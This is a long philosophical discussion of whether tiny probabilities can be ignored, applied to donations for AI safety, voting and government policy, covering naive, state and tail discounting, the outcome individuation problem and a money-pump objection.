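Two philosophers' arguments might justify the donor in thinking of herself as part of a group. Alexander Dietz suggests that groups have reasons of their own. If the donors together have a reason to prevent a catastrophe, each may have a reason to do her part. Julia Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to it, provided that the result is still undecided and depends partly on whether enough people act. This seems to fit the donor quite well. It may not fit the asteroid case, since Nefsky has doubted that cases where each person has an independent chance of success are collective problems of the kind she has in mind.

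Two other justifications come from general theories of right action. Rule consequentialists judge acts by the rules whose acceptance would have the best consequences, and these presumably include a rule of helping to reduce existential risks. Evidential decision theorists choose the act that would give them the best expectations if they learned they had chosen it. For them, the donor's decision to give may be evidence that similar people will give too. This justifies giving only if her choice is good evidence about theirs.

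A commenter on an online summary of Kosonen's paper objects that none of this should move a welfarist consequentialist, someone who judges options solely by how well off people end up. Such a person compares the probabilities of better and worse results under each option she has. The chance that 100,000 donors prevent a catastrophe isn't among those probabilities, because calculating it requires her to consider deciding what all of them will do, which isn't one of her options. If she has little influence over them, the commenter sees no reason why their combined chance should matter to her.

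The commenter considers both of the general theories. Rule consequentialism may avoid collective failure in a world where everyone follows the same rule, but the donor doesn't live in that world, and acting as if she did could produce worse results by her own lights. Evidential decision theory is more promising. But the commenter doubts that it makes enough difference unless one counts similar agents across an enormous universe or many universes. (The commenter thinks it fairly likely that such agents exist, and so finds longtermism plausible anyway.)

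This objection is convincing on its own terms, and it explains why adding up chances seems much more reasonable when they all belong to one person. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries a risk of injury of about eight in a million, far below Buffon's threshold. Someone who did this once a day for seventy years would have nearly a one-in-five chance of injury. Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith, who also defends ignoring small probabilities, hold that a person should evaluate her own relevantly similar choices together, so neither has to recommend crossing without looking. The pedestrian controls all those crossings, whereas the donor controls only one gift out of 100,000 and must take what the other donors do as given.

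Collective difference-making also makes a person's reasons depend on strangers who may be very far away. An operator with one weak defence system should fire only if enough others face the same choice. Kosonen extends the case to many planets, each with its own asteroid and its own unreliable defence. If the inhabitants ignore one another, none of them fires, and every planet is probably lost. If they count everyone, the right choice on Earth depends on how many civilisations are threatened elsewhere, which nobody knows. And if the group is large enough, its members may hardly ever ignore a small probability, so the principle undoes much of what discounting was supposed to achieve.

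A donor who accepts only reasons based on results available to her, and who has a threshold of one in a million, can therefore consistently decline to give to AI safety. She then has to accept the same reasoning wherever her own contribution is tiny, including cases where most people think contributing makes sense.

### The comparison with voting

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* uses voting as its test case. It puts the chance that a single vote decides an election at k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the race is. With 150 million voters, the chance is between one in 15 million and one in 150 million. With more than ten million voters, it is below one in a million even in the closest race.

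People who defend voting for its results usually reply that the stakes grow with the electorate. Suppose the better party would make each of n people $100 better off, and a vote has a 1/n chance of deciding the election. The vote is then worth 1/n × n × $100 = $100 to society, whether n is a thousand or a billion. Kosonen points out that someone who ignores small probabilities can't give this reply. If they ignore probabilities below one in a million, they must count the expected benefit of a vote in a large country as zero, however much depends on the result.

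The comparison with voting is awkward for the No Difference Argument, but it has limits. Many people vote out of duty, or because a party's margin of victory affects what it does afterwards, and these reasons still apply even if the chance of deciding the election should be ignored. Voting also takes only an hour or so, and someone can think that a tiny chance of improving a country's government is worth that much time without thinking that a tiny chance of averting extinction is worth $10,000.

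A commenter on the post suggests another difference. In this view, small probabilities are acceptable if there is good evidence for them. Past elections and well-understood models support the estimate for a vote. The commenter would likewise accept a one-in-a-trillion chance that a new asteroid-tracking programme would avert extinction, if that number came from astronomical data. A probability is suspect when somebody has more or less made it up, because it could then easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. By that standard, the donor's one in ten billion is suspect, given what Greaves and MacAskill say about the evidence, even though it is at most about 670 times smaller than the chance of a decisive vote among 150 million.

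A reply to that comment proposes lowering a doubtful estimate and then treating the result like any other probability. This seems better than ruling the estimate out. If the donor distrusts her one in ten billion and cuts it by a factor of a thousand, 10¹⁴ future lives still give her gift an expected value of ten lives, four times that of bednets. If she cuts it by a factor of 10,000, bednets have the higher expected value. Neither result depends on a threshold, and people can argue about the size of the cut.

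### Larger donors, laboratory staff and governments

State discounting gives different advice to actors with more influence. If we keep Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about spending and assume that influence is proportional to money spent, we can calculate how much someone must spend for their chance of averting a catastrophe to reach each threshold.

| Threshold | Spending needed if the risk is 1 in 1,000 | Spending needed if the risk is 1 in 10 |
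|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | about $690 million | about $6.9 million |
| De minimis: 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Monton: 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵ | 5 cents | less than 1 cent |

The largest figures are probably too low, since the tenth billion dollars is likely to achieve less than the first. But the table shows that a big foundation can have a strong reason to fund AI safety when an ordinary donor with the same beliefs has none. That reason appears abruptly when a grant becomes large enough to reach the threshold. With a risk of one in a thousand and a threshold of one in a million, a $99 million grant is worth nothing, while a $100 million grant is worth 100 million lives in expectation if 10¹⁴ are at stake. Paying the $100 million in ten instalments would make it worthless again, unless the foundation evaluates its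 payments together, as Monton and Smith recommend.

Kosonen notes that some people may also have a non-negligible effect through their work. Suppose safety research costs $500,000 per researcher per year, including salary, computing and overheads. Then $1 billion pays for 2,000 years of work. An average researcher who spends twenty years on it has a one in ten million chance of averting a catastrophe if the risk is one in a thousand, and a one in 100,000 chance if the risk is one in ten. So the size of the risk can determine whether laboratory staff pass the regulators' threshold, unlike the $10,000 donor. Someone with authority over whether a laboratory trains or releases a dangerous system presumably has a much better chance than the average researcher, but we can't estimate how much better from spending.

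Even the $1 billion programme might seem fanatical, according to a summary of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, because it has only a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, while the money could almost certainly help many people now. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most pressing objections to their view. They reply, in part, that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether one in 100,000 is small enough for the objection to apply.

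Governments can do more than fund research. If a society could remove a one-in-1,000 risk entirely by stopping the development of the most capable AI systems, its probability of making a difference would be one in 1,000, ten times Buffon's threshold. If other countries carried on and stopping removed only a twentieth of the risk, the probability would be one in 20,000, which is below Buffon's threshold but above the other three. Thornley's objection has little force against such a policy. Even when the risk of a catastrophe is high, it is doubtful that one person can avert it, but much less doubtful that a major government can.

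The members of a society still have to apply the rule to their own choices. Suppose a bill would remove the whole one-in-1,000 risk, and a legislator has a one-in-100 chance of casting the deciding vote. Her chance of averting a catastrophe is one in 100,000, the same as the $1 billion programme's. If a citizen has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election that determines whether the bill passes, his chance of averting a catastrophe is one in ten billion, the same as the donor's. With a threshold of one in a million, the society has a reason to pass the bill and the legislator has a reason to vote for it, but no citizen has a reason, on these grounds, to vote for a government that would pass it.

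## How dividing up outcomes changes what is ignored

Before comparing an outcome's probability with a threshold, we have to decide how specifically to describe the outcome. "AI causes a catastrophe" can be treated as one outcome or divided into many more specific ones, such as a catastrophe in 2031 or one that begins with a cyberattack. Naive discounting ignores improbable outcomes but has no rule for making this choice. Kosonen calls this the outcome individuation problem, and she calls the equivalent for state discounting the state individuation problem. Expected value theory has neither problem, because the contributions of the specific outcomes always add up to the contribution of the general one.

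### A 1 percent risk in a million pieces

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, and it is equally likely to happen in any hour and from any of a dozen causes. Whether this risk reaches Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 depends on whether we treat the catastrophe as one outcome or divide it by hour and cause.

| How we divide the catastrophe | Number of pieces | Probability of each piece | At Buffon's threshold |
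|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 in 100 | Counts |
| By year | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | Counts |
| By month | 120 | 1 in 12,000 | Ignored |
| By cause, day and hour | about 1 million | about 1 in 100 million | Ignored |

If a $1 billion programme would halve the risk, and 10¹⁴ future lives depend on avoiding a catastrophe, the programme is worth 500 billion lives when we divide outcomes by year and nothing when we divide them by month. Two people who agree about every probability and the value of every outcome could still disagree completely about the programme because one divides outcomes by year and the other by month.

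Dividing by month also makes the rule oddly sensitive to timing. If the same 1 percent risk fell within five years instead of ten, each month would have a probability of one in 6,000 and would count. A policy that spread the risk over ten years instead of five would therefore appear to eliminate it, even though a catastrophe would be no less likely overall.

In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen gives the example of a pandemic that causes an existential catastrophe between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055. She finds it difficult to see how naive discounting avoids ignoring the risk in each such hour, even when the overall risk is high.

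State discounting has the same problem, and it is worst for the actor with the most influence. Suppose a society could remove the whole 1 percent risk by stopping frontier AI development. The state "catastrophe only if development continues" has a probability of 1 percent, which is above the threshold, so the rule counts it. If we divide that state by cause, day and hour, each of the resulting states falls below the threshold. The rule then treats stopping and continuing as equally safe, and considers only what the society would give up by stopping.

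Describing the states differently doesn't help the donor with $10,000. Her chance of averting a catastrophe was one in ten billion, and dividing that state further only produces less probable states. She can't merge it with a more probable state either, because in each of the other two states, at least one of her options, giving or doing nothing, leads to a different result than it does in this one.

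### Fine, coarse and ordinary descriptions

The rule gives no answer if we describe outcomes in as much detail as possible, though that might seem the least arbitrary choice because it leaves nothing out. Survival then also breaks up into outcomes that are each too improbable to count, and the rule requires dividing by the total probability of the outcomes we kept, which is zero.

Kosonen considers lowering the threshold in such cases until at least some outcomes count, but this may still leave the catastrophe ignored. Suppose we divide both survival and the catastrophe into a million equal pieces. Each piece of survival has a probability of about one in a million, and each piece of the catastrophe one in 100 million. A threshold of one in two million counts survival but still ignores the catastrophe. In other cases no threshold works. If somebody throws an ideally sharp dart at a board,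 the probability that it hits any particular point may be zero. Beckstead and Thomas give a similar example, a prize of x years of happy life, where x is a random number between 0 and 1.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests merging each point with its neighbours until the groups are probable enough to survive discounting. This deals with the dart, but somebody still has to decide how large a neighbourhood should be, and if neighbourhoods are large enough, discounting turns back into expected value theory, which defeats its purpose. Pascal, for example, gives the mugger one chance in 10¹⁵ of delivering 10¹⁸ happy days. If he treats "I hand over the ten livres" as a single outcome, and values it at the average of everything that might follow, its probability is 1 and its value includes an expected 1,000 happy days, so he pays.

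Most people would choose something in between and divide the possibilities by ordinary causes, such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, as Ord and others do when they present their estimates. But this doesn't settle whether AI risk counts in the cases where the sceptic's argument might succeed. Suppose the sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in 20,000 gives the same probability to extinction from pandemics and from nuclear war. If she treats these as three outcomes, each falls below Buffon's threshold and she ignores them all. If she treats human extinction as one outcome, its probability is about one in 6,700 and it counts. A programme that halves the AI part of the risk is then worth 2.5 billion lives rather than nothing.

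The same trick works in the other direction. Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in 5,000 could divide it equally among misuse, accidents and systems that escape human control. Each would have a probability of one in 15,000, and she could ignore all three. Ordinary language doesn't determine whether AI counts as one cause or three. Kosonen makes a similar complaint about the three states in her version of the No Difference Argument. An AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, and she sees no reason to privilege the level of description "an AI catastrophe happens".

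Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, tries to keep the idea of a negligible risk but measure it by something other than probability. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, explain the proposal using Smith's example of a house that has a one in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos. There are two types of asbestos, each with a probability of one in 20,000. If the threshold is one in 15,000, the owner can ignore the risk of either type alone but not the risk of asbestos in general.

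Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, meaning that they would need some special explanation. A bus taking much longer than usual is abnormal because there must be a reason, such as a breakdown, whereas your opponent getting a better hand than yours at poker is just bad luck. Abnormality doesn't add up the way probability does. Asbestos of one type or the other is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal type, so if asbestos in general is normal enough to count, at least one of the types is too. Probabilities still determine how much weight each remaining outcome gets.

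Lundgren and Stefánsson object that abnormal events can be likely, and that the worst events are sometimes the most abnormal. Radon, a radioactive gas, is normal in some places, but extreme concentrations of it are abnormal everywhere, so the rule might let people ignore the deadliest levels while counting milder ones. The objection is powerful when applied to AI. Human extinction has never happened and would surely call for a special explanation, so a society might be allowed to ignore it even while believing it was 10 percent likely. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers the published objections and outlines possible changes to his theory. In the AI case, he could reply that abnormality depends on a person's evidence, and that somebody with good evidence that AI systems will escape control would not find a catastrophe abnormal. The sceptic and her opponents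 would then have to argue about what is normal for a technology with no precedent, which seems no easier than arguing about probabilities.

### Dividing outcomes by their utility

Kosonen thinks the most obvious non-arbitrary method is to treat two outcomes as the same whenever a person has no preference between them. For someone who is indifferent between winning a dollar and eating an apple, these are one outcome. The method handles Pascal's mugging well, because the combined probability of all the ways of getting something as good as 10¹⁸ happy days is still tiny.

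The method does not solve the problem of dates, because it treats outcomes with different utilities as separate. If life is good, later extinction has higher utility, even if hardly anyone would care whether humanity died out at one o'clock or at two. With eight billion people alive, an extra hour adds up to about 900,000 years of human life, or more than 11,000 lifetimes of eighty years. Even an extra second adds about 250 years.

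Dividing up outcomes can make the rule ignore even a near-certain catastrophe. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within fifty years, with every day equally likely, and a 1 percent chance that humanity survives and has a future of some fixed value. The probability of extinction on any particular day is about one in 18,400, which is below Buffon's threshold, while the probability of survival is above it. The rule therefore drops every extinction date and raises the probability of survival from 1 percent to 100 percent, so a programme that would remove the danger has no value under the rule. The same problem arises with Monton's much lower threshold if we divide the fifty years into slices shorter than a microsecond.

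The natural repair is to round the utilities, so that outcomes of nearly equal value are treated as one. This looks reasonable when 10¹⁴ lives are at stake. Fifty more years for eight billion people come to about five billion lifetimes, or 0.005 percent of the total, so rounding to the nearest 1 percent would put every extinction date in the same group. But for someone who cares only about people now alive, extinction tomorrow is far worse than extinction in fifty years, and the same rounding would leave many separate outcomes. How much to round is also a matter of choice, and a trivial change in value could move an outcome near the edge of a group into one that is ignored.

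### Ranking the worse programme higher

Dividing states by utility also makes baseline state discounting prefer the worse of Kosonen's two space programmes. The table shows how many billions of years humanity survives under each programme. With neither programme, it survives one billion years. Both programmes have the same small cost, which doesn't affect the comparison.

| Event | Probability | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
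|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1% | 5 | 2 |
| C | 1% | 5 | 5 |
| D | 95% | 1 | 1 |

Programme 1 does better than Programme 2 in event B and equally well in every other event, so it statewise dominates Programme 2. Its expected value is 1.11 billion years, compared with 1.08 billion for Programme 2. But baseline state discounting divides the states separately for each programme, and with a threshold just above 2 percent, it ranks Programme 2 higher.

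1. Under Programme 1, events B and C both lead to five billion years, so they form one state with a probability of 2 percent. The rule drops it. What remains is worth (0.03 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ÷ 0.98, or about 1.03.
2. Under Programme 2, event B leads to two billion years and joins event A in a state with a probability of 4 percent. The rule drops only event C. What remains is worth (0.04 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ÷ 0.99, or about 1.04.

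Programme 1 loses because its better result in event B, five billion years rather than two billion, moves that event from a group that counts to one that the rule ignores. Using ordinary expected utility to break ties doesn't help, because 1.03 and 1.04 aren't tied. The threshold here is implausibly high, but the problem remains when we lower it. If we divide the threshold and the probabilities of events A, B and C by 200, and give the remaining probability to event D, the threshold is just above Buffon's and Programme 2 still comes out ahead.

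Naive discounting makes the same mistake. Kosonen compares two gambles with a threshold of 0.03. The first pays $10 with probability 0.5, $100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The second is the same, except that it pays $100 instead of $10 in one case that has probability 0.01. The second gamble is plainly better, but after the rule drops the $100 prizes, it is worth $5 and the first is worth about $5.05.

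Using the same four events for both programmes would avoid the space programme result. Events B and C would then both be ignored, and expected utility would break the resulting tie in favour of Programme 1. But if the division depends on all the options under consideration, adding an option that nobody chooses can reverse the ranking of the others, as it did with the donor's bednets and safety projects.

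### Local risks and global ones

Regulators face a version of this problem when they decide whose risks to consider together. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that no single threshold can suit every population. A one-in-a-trillion risk of death for each person sounds negligible, but in a population of 10²⁰ it would mean about 100 million deaths. If the threshold instead depends on population size, a risk we ignore when considering one town may count when we consider the whole country.

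Suppose 100,000 towns each consider allowing a chemical that has a one in 20,000 chance of killing one resident. Each town can ignore the risk under Buffon's threshold. But if they all allow the chemical, and the risks are independent, an average of five people will die, and the chance that nobody dies is less than 1 percent. To avoid treating an almost certain death as negligible, a regulator must consider all the towns together. She must then also consider future residents, and how the chemical will combine with others that nobody has introduced yet. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the principle either lets people ignore risks they shouldn't or requires more knowledge than anyone has.

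A society that reviews frontier AI development every month would be in the same position as the towns. With a 1 percent risk spread over ten years, each monthly decision to continue carries a risk of one in 12,000, so the society could ignore the risk 120 times in a row. Describing the outcomes better would not help, because each month brings a separate decision. Evaluating similar choices together, as Monton and Nicholas Smith advise, would help only if the society can estimate how many more decisions it will face.

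Lundgren and Stefánsson also give a practical example of how ignoring small risks violates statewise dominance. Two playground paints are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. A rule that ignores this risk treats the paints as equally good. If the rule uses the ignored risk to break ties, it selects the safer paint, but if that paint costs a cent more, there is no tie, and the rule recommends the other one.

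The risk researchers Aven and Seif defended the de minimis principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice", as Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) report in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* It is true that nobody can investigate every risk. One might also restrict the principle to risks that we understand well, or use a lower threshold for those we don't. Lundgren and Stefánsson anticipated this in their 2020 paper and replied that their objections apply at every level of knowledge where the principle has a threshold. The restriction would in any case make the principle less useful to a sceptic about AI risk, because hardly anyone claims to know the probability of an AI catastrophe well.

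### What is left of the sceptic's argument

Someone who thinks the risk from AI is 1 percent or 10 percent cannot reasonably ignore it by treating a catastrophe on each possible day as a separate outcome. The same method would let her ignore an almost certain catastrophe. A sceptic whose estimate for AI as a whole is already below her threshold is a harder case, but she has to explain why extinction caused by AI is a separate outcome from extinction caused by anything else. If she groups outcomes by utility, and rounds enough that extinction on different days counts as one outcome, extinction from AI and extinction from a pandemic will usually fall in the same group. The total risk of extinction then has to be below her threshold, which is much harder to defend than a low estimate for AI alone.

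The No Difference Argument holds up better, at least for the donor, because her chance of averting a catastrophe is tiny however we divide the states. Its defender might say that we should divide the states according to what the donor wants to know, which is whether her gift will avert a catastrophe. Kosonen's three states are the possible answers to that question. This is a sensible way to think about one gift, but as a general rule it allows anyone to change the advice by asking a more specific question. A society could do this by asking whether stopping AI development would prevent a catastrophe on a particular day.

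Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls ignoring improbable states "inescapably partition-sensitive". This is a decisive objection to naive and state discounting as they stand, because they give no advice until somebody supplies a partition, and even with the most principled one available they can recommend a dominated option. It doesn't follow that we should accept fanaticism. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, agrees that ignoring improbable outcomes makes a rule "extremely sensitive" to how we divide them, but still rejects fanaticism. He favours ignoring tiny probabilities of extreme values, or of making an extreme difference, with a vague threshold instead of a sharp one. Vagueness alone would not solve the problem, since one in 100 million is clearly below any vague threshold near Buffon's.

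It helps to consider the probability of a result at least as bad as a given one, rather than the probability of that exact result. In the example of a 1 percent extinction risk over ten years, if nothing else threatens humanity, the chance of a result at least as bad as extinction on the last day is 1 percent, whether we divide the decade into months or microseconds. Beckstead and Thomas use these cumulative probabilities to build a rule they call tail discounting.

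## Tail discounting

Tail discounting ignores only the very best and very worst possible outcomes. An improbable outcome keeps its full weight as long as there is a fair chance of something worse and a fair chance of something better. A sceptic about AI risk therefore has to show that extinction is very unlikely and also that there is very little chance of anything worse.

### How the rule works

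Kosonen evaluates a prospect in five steps, where t is the discounting threshold:

1. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Starting with the worst, remove outcomes until their probabilities add up to t. If the last one is too probable to fit, remove only part of its probability.
3. Do the same from the other end, starting with the best.
4. Divide the remaining probabilities by 1 − 2t, so that they add up to one.
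5. Take the expected utility of what remains.

As a formula, this is

EUₜ(X) = Σ q(o) · u(o) ÷ (1 − 2t)

where q(o) is the part of outcome o's probability that remains after trimming. The prospect with the higher EUₜ is better. If two prospects tie, the better one is the one with the higher ordinary expected utility, tails included.

The two space programmes show why it matters that the rule can remove only part of an outcome's probability. With a threshold of 2 percent, trimming the top slice removes all of Programme 1's 2 percent chance that humanity lasts five billion years. It removes Programme 2's 1 percent chance of five billion years and one of the four percentage points of its chance of two billion. Both programmes then have the same outcomes left, worth about 1.03 billion years, and ordinary expected utility correctly breaks the tie in favour of Programme 1. The rule avoids the mistake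 because it cuts the same ranks from both prospects, so a prospect that is at least as good as another at every rank remains so after trimming.

Describing outcomes in more detail doesn't change the result of tail discounting. Suppose extinction is the worst outcome and has a probability of 0.1 percent, divided by date and cause into a million outcomes with a probability of one in a billion each. A threshold of one in 10,000 removes 100,000 of these outcomes and leaves 900,000, with a total probability of 0.09 percent. Treating extinction as a single outcome also leaves 0.09 percent. The rule also works for Beckstead and Thomas's random prize of between 0 and 1 years of happy life, where a threshold of 1 percent removes the results below 0.01 and above 0.99.

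### A 0.1 percent risk of extinction

The share of an extinction risk that counts depends on how likely futures worse than extinction are. The table uses Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000, or 0.01 percent, and assumes that most futures are better than extinction.

| Chance of a future worse than extinction | Chance of extinction from AI | What the bottom slice removes | Chance of extinction that still counts |
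|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | Some of the worse futures | 0.1% |
| None | 0.1% | A tenth of the extinction risk | 0.09% |
| None | 0.001% | All of the extinction risk and some of the next-worst futures | None |
| 5% | 0.001% | Some of the worse futures | 0.001% |

(Rescaling then raises each figure in the last column by a negligible 0.02%.) In general, suppose futures worse than extinction have probability w and extinction has probability e. If w is at least t, all of e counts. If w is less than t, only w + e − t counts, or nothing if that is negative.

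In the last row of the table, an extinction risk of one in 100,000 counts in full even though it is a tenth of the threshold, which is awkward for the Low Risks Argument. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in 20,000 could ignore it under naive discounting, given a suitable partition, but not under tail discounting if she also thinks one future in twenty is worse than extinction.

Tail discounting also counts small changes in risk, because it applies its threshold to an outcome's rank and not to the size of the change. Suppose the donor lowers a 0.1 percent risk by one in ten billion, extinction is worth nothing, and averting it leads to a good future worth 10¹⁴ lives. The slices that the rule discards at the two ends stay the same size whether or not she gives. Her gift therefore moves one ten-billionth of probability from extinction to a good future within the part that the rule keeps, which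 is worth 10,000 lives, as it is under expected value. The gift is worth the same if extinction is the worst outcome, since the counted risk then falls from 0.09 percent by the same one ten-billionth.

Tail discounting removes some of the odd jumps in the other rules. Under state discounting, a grant slightly too small to reach the threshold is worth nothing, whereas under tail discounting a $99 million grant is worth 99 percent as much as a $100 million one. Naive discounting greatly overvalued a programme that lowered the risk from one in 9,000 to one in 11,000. If extinction is the worst outcome, tail discounting gives that programme a little over half its ordinary expected value, because it ignores the part of the reduction below one in 10,000.

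### Are futures worse than extinction likely enough?

Kosonen thinks it plausible that outcomes better and worse than extinction are both likely enough to keep extinction out of the discounted tails. Human and animal suffering may already make the value of the world negative, and that could continue. But technological progress could also make the future very good.

At Buffon's threshold, the premise needs only a one in 10,000 chance of a future worse than extinction, much less than the 5 percent in the example. To deny it, you would have to be more than 99.99 percent sure that humanity's survival will not turn out worse than its extinction. It's hard to see what could justify that much confidence about the distant future. Someone could instead deny the premise on ethical grounds, by holding that any future with people in it is better than none. But if they accept a 0.1 percent risk of extinction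 from AI, ranking extinction last means that only a tenth of that risk is discounted. The premise is therefore decisive only for people whose estimate of the risk is already near or below the threshold.

If some futures are worse than extinction, averting extinction might lead to one of them, which makes it less valuable to the donor. Suppose 5 percent of the futures in which humanity survives are as bad as the others are good. Averting extinction is then worth about a tenth less than if all of them were good. Tail discounting can discard the futures that some people fear most. If AI has a one in 20,000 chance of causing suffering on a scale far worse than extinction, and nothing else is that bad, that possibility falls entirely within the bottom slice of outcomes that the rule discards.

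A stranger problem is that extinction's rank can depend on matters nobody can affect. Suppose extinction is the worst thing that could happen on Earth and has a one in 100,000 chance of happening. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a distant civilisation is suffering so badly that its misery outweighs anything that happens here. The worst 0.01 percent of outcomes now all involve that civilisation, so 99 percent of the extinction risk moves into the middle of the ranking and counts. But if astronomers found out whether the distant suffering was real, extinction would return to the bottom of the ranking whichever answer they got, and the donor would ignore it. She therefore has a reason to reduce AI risk only while she doesn't know, which is the pattern Wilkinson found absurd in his Indus Valley case.

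### Does the rule miss the point of discounting?

Many people who want to ignore small probabilities would object that tail discounting fails to do so when it values a one-in-ten-billion chance at 10,000 lives. Kosonen raises this objection herself, and also notes that tail discounting can recommend paying Pascal's mugger. The mugger offers 10¹⁸ happy days, or about 34 trillion lifetimes of eighty years. If Pascal cares about everybody's happiness, expects a future of about 10¹⁴ lives, and thinks there is a 1 percent chance of 10¹⁵, the mugger's gift would not lift the total into the top slice of outcomes, which tail discounting ignores. Pascal's tiny chance of receiving the gift counts almost in full, so he pays.

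The rule still limits the mugger, who can't always overcome doubt by promising more. Once the total reaches the level where the top slice begins, further happy days matter only as a tie-breaker. If that level is 10¹⁵ lives and Pascal gives the story one chance in 10³⁰, no promise is worth even a second of happiness to him. The same ceiling applies to the donor, who can't count enormous futures so unlikely that they fall within the top slice. Tail discounting therefore blocks fanaticism, but it still allows people to act on a minute chance of changing something important. The donor's critics usually object to both, so they need another rule for the second.

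Beckstead and Thomas, who formulated tail discounting without endorsing it, also object to how it treats probabilities near the threshold. If there is nothing to gain otherwise, creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability one trillionth of a percent below the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability two trillionths of a percent greater. The rule also still allows long shots just above the threshold. If the threshold is one in 100,000, then for any sure payoff, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of some larger finite payoff is better. Anyone troubled by a gamble at odds of one in 100,000 would be about as troubled by this one.

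### Trimming the difference one makes

Kosonen describes another version, baseline tail discounting, that fits the critics' intuition better. It compares an option with a baseline, usually doing nothing, by working out how much better or worse the option would be in each state of the world. It then ranks these differences from the greatest loss to the greatest gain and trims a slice of t from each end.

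For the donor, the difference is zero except for a one-in-ten-billion chance of gaining 10¹⁴ lives. That chance is far smaller than the top slice, so tail discounting removes it. The next table applies both versions to Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI, with a threshold of one in 10,000 and a 5 percent chance of futures worse than extinction. It leaves out the costs of acting.

| Actor | Reduction in risk | Value under tail discounting | Value under baseline tail discounting |
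|---|---|---|---|
| Donor with $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 10,000 lives | Nothing |
| $1 billion programme | 1 in 100,000 | 1 billion lives | Nothing |
| Society that removes the whole risk | 1 in 1,000 | 100 billion lives | 90 billion lives |

With a threshold of one in a million, the programme would be worth 900 million lives under the baseline version, but the donor's gift would still be worth nothing. This is a stronger form of the No Difference Argument, because the baseline version gives the same answer however finely one divides the states, whereas state discounting could support the argument only with a convenient partition. Kosonen's reply about what donors can achieve together is no more or less convincing here than before.

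The baseline version also avoids the trouble with distant civilisations. Their suffering is the same whether or not the donor gives, so it cancels out when she takes the difference. But Wilkinson has shown that anybody who rejects fanaticism must either let such background facts affect the ranking or sometimes prefer an option with worse prospects overall. Baseline tail discounting does the latter. Suppose a disaster will leave between 0 and 99 survivors, with each number equally likely, and the threshold is 2 percent. One policy saves one extra person whatever happens. Another saves 101 people if there would otherwise be no survivors, and nobody in any other case.

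Under the policy that saves one extra person, the number of survivors is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. The other policy has the same possible outcomes, except that 101 replaces 100, so anybody who cares only about how many people survive should prefer it. The baseline rule ranks it lower because the rule trims away its only benefit, which has a probability of 1 percent. A donor who chooses this version because it lets her ignore AI risk has to accept that following it can also lead to fewer survivors.

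### Independence and the money pump

In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen says that tail discounting has "one big problem", which is that a clever trader can exploit anyone who follows it. This is possible because tail discounting violates Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. According to Independence, if X is better than Y, then a given chance of X, with Z otherwise, is better than the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise. The rationale is that Z is common to both options, so it shouldn't affect the choice between them.

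Kosonen's example uses a threshold of 1 percent. Safe always pays $0, while Gamble is equally likely to pay $1 or lose $1,000,000, so Safe is obviously better. Now suppose an agent has a 98 percent chance of receiving $1 and chooses between Safe and Gamble only in the remaining 2 percent of cases.

| Option | 1% | 1% | 98% | Value after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, or else Safe | $0 | $0 | $1 | about $0.99 |
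| $1, or else Gamble | −$1,000,000 | $1 | $1 | $1 |

Trimming removes the entire million-dollar loss but only half of the chance of getting nothing, so the mixture with Gamble ranks higher, and would do so however large the loss was.

A money pump is a series of trades that leads somebody to pay for what she could have kept for free. Kosonen adapts one from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson:

1. The agent owns the mixture with Gamble.
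2. A trader offers to replace it with an identical mixture for a fee of half a cent. If she refuses and the 2 percent case comes up, he will let her swap Gamble for Safe.
3. She knows that she would make that swap, because Safe is better than Gamble. Refusing therefore amounts to choosing the mixture with Safe, worth about $0.99.
4. Paying the fee leaves her with the mixture with Gamble, worth $0.995, so she pays.

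She could have had the same mixture for free by refusing both offers. Her payment only removed a choice she would have wanted to make.

One reply is that she should plan to refuse the fee and keep Gamble if the 2 percent case comes up, and then stick to that plan. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and people who reject Independence for other reasons often rely on it. Kosonen thinks it is hopeless here, because the agent would be accepting an even chance of losing a million dollars in order to win one. Even if the special case had a probability of 1.01 percent and Gamble lost the money 99 times out of 100, the rule would still favour planning to take Gamble.

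Another reply is for the agent to judge each offer without thinking ahead. This defeats the trader's scheme, but he can run it in reverse. He starts her with the mixture with Safe, charges her half a cent to swap it for the mixture with Gamble, and lets her swap back if the 2 percent case comes up. She ends up with what she started with, but has paid the fee. She could also adopt a special rule against paying more for a plan than she has to. Kosonen answers that the trader need only offer a mixture with a very slightly better chance of a good result, so that the two plans are no longer identical. The agent will then pay a fixed fee for an improvement as small as the trader likes.

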